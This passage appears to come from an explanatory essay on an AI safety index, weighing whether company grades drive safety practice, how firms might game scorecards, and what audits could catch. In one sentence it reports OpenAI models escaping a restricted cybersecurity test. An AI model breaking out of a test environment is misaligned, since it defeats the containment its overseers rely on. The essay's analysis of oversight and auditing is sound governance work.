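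This doesn't show that the index caused Google to act. The account comes from the index's publisher, who doesn't say what Google would have done without the index. Being more open about a policy also doesn't show that whistleblowers are safer, and the 2026 experts still noted complaints of retaliation at Google DeepMind. Survey participation isn't clearly rising. Five of eight companies answered in 2025 and five of nine in 2026, when Meta joined and xAI dropped out.

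Meta's rise from sixth place to fourth has several possible explanations. It published a more detailed safety framework, but so did other companies as legal deadlines approached in Europe and the United States. Meta had also changed its leadership. A scorecard might have contributed, but nobody could tell from the grades whether it did.

The evidence that companies respond to standards they set in public is somewhat better. Karnofsky believes Anthropic's models became much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons because its policy required it. Staff in many departments had to cooperate, and the policy gave them a shared goal. He isn't sure the result was worth the effort. His account is an insider's opinion of his own project, but it fits Kolstad's finding that surgeons responded more to their own standing than to the prospect of new patients.

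The institute added indicators on safety incidents and military work in 2026. A better test would compare how companies' practices on these two subjects changed from before the addition to after it with how practices changed on subjects the index still ignores. With only nine companies, the test could detect only a large effect.

### What do companies object to?

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises developers of open models like its own. The company argued that its customers can build in whatever safety controls they need, and that open models are a check on "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors" what is safe.

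This is partly right, because outsiders can examine an open model without its developer's permission, which avoids some of the problems with the evidence on closed models. An index that relies heavily on company documents may give too little credit for this access. But customers who can add safety controls can also remove them, and examining a model doesn't show how its developer makes decisions.

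Karnofsky objects to how people judge safety policies in general. He thinks that critics treat any loosening of a commitment as dishonourable, which discourages companies from admitting mistakes. Strict rules can also backfire, because staff who find a rule unreasonable may satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose. Graders should take this seriously, because if they mark down every weakened pledge more harshly than a pledge that was never made, companies will learn to promise less. But the argument is also convenient for a company that has just dropped a burdensome promise, so graders need some way to check whether a new rule is an improvement or is just easier to meet.

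### How far does the comparison with hospitals and law schools go?

AI companies may have less reason to game a safety scorecard than law schools had to game their ranking. A law school that fell in the ranking lost applicants, but it is unclear what an AI company loses when its grade falls. Four of the nine companies didn't answer the institute's survey, even though answering counts towards the grade, which suggests that those four weren't determined to raise their scores.

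eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) suggests that the index is more useful for judging how suppliers govern themselves than for ranking products. If large customers or governments began to require a minimum, companies would have much more to gain from a higher grade. Campbell's law predicts that gaming would then increase.

Grades are harder to predict because the experts choose their own weights, but AI companies can still work out how to raise them, since the institute publishes its grading sheets and a list of recommendations for each company. It tells Mistral, for example, to publish a safety framework. Mistral could publish a sincere one or an empty one, and the experts would have to tell the difference.

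There are so few companies that journalists and researchers read every change Anthropic makes to its policy, which helps them spot gaming. But the small number also makes a scorecard's effects much harder to measure. Researchers in the New York case could compare dozens of hospitals with hospitals in states without report cards. The index covers nearly all the leading AI companies, so there is no similar group to compare them with.

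The most important difference is that Dranove and colleagues could look for harm that the published death rates missed, while AI catastrophes are too rare for researchers to do the same. If AI companies' grades improved for ten years without a catastrophe, it could mean that the companies had reduced risk or only that they had written better documents. Researchers would have to study smaller failures instead, such as the incident eWeek mentions, in which OpenAI models escaped from a restricted cybersecurity test.

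### What could outsiders check?

An auditor with access to a company's records could catch several of these tactics. She could compare the published results with the original test logs, find tests that the company ran but never reported, and check that it tested the version of the model it released. She could also see whether testers made a serious effort to bring out the model's dangerous abilities. The audits Illinois will require could cover some of this if auditors ask for these records as well as the unredacted documents.

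But an auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own framework would find nothing wrong with a threshold the company had raised the month before. Audits of law schools' job figures had the same weakness. The institute's experts warn that the Illinois audits will matter only if the state enforces them rigorously.

Anthropic already commits to two kinds of outside check. About once a year, it will pay a third party to review whether it followed the main procedures in its policy, but not whether its decisions were good. Reviewers with no financial interest in Anthropic will also read a nearly complete version of its risk report, assess its reasoning and publish their views, including any disagreements.

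This second review is compulsory only if a model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the report leaves out important information. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. As safeguards against abuse, at least 200 employees will see the full report, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, can demand a review at any time. Still, Williams and Freund conclude that for now Anthropic will be "grading its own homework". The company says that no well-established organisations exist to do such reviews, but Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create them by promising to hire them.

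Evaluators who worked inside a company all year could see things that an annual auditor would miss. They could test models that staff were using before the public had access, and notice if managers cancelled an awkward test or moved engineers away from security. But they would depend on the company for access, and might grow reluctant to embarrass people they saw every day. To be useful to the public, they would need the right to publish their findings without the company's approval.

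Some checks would cost much less. Companies could announce their planned tests before knowing the results, so that a missing result would be obvious. Leaderboard operators could publish the score of every version a company submits. Scorecard publishers could compare what companies tell them with what those companies tell regulators, much as U.S. News did with law schools' test scores in 1995.
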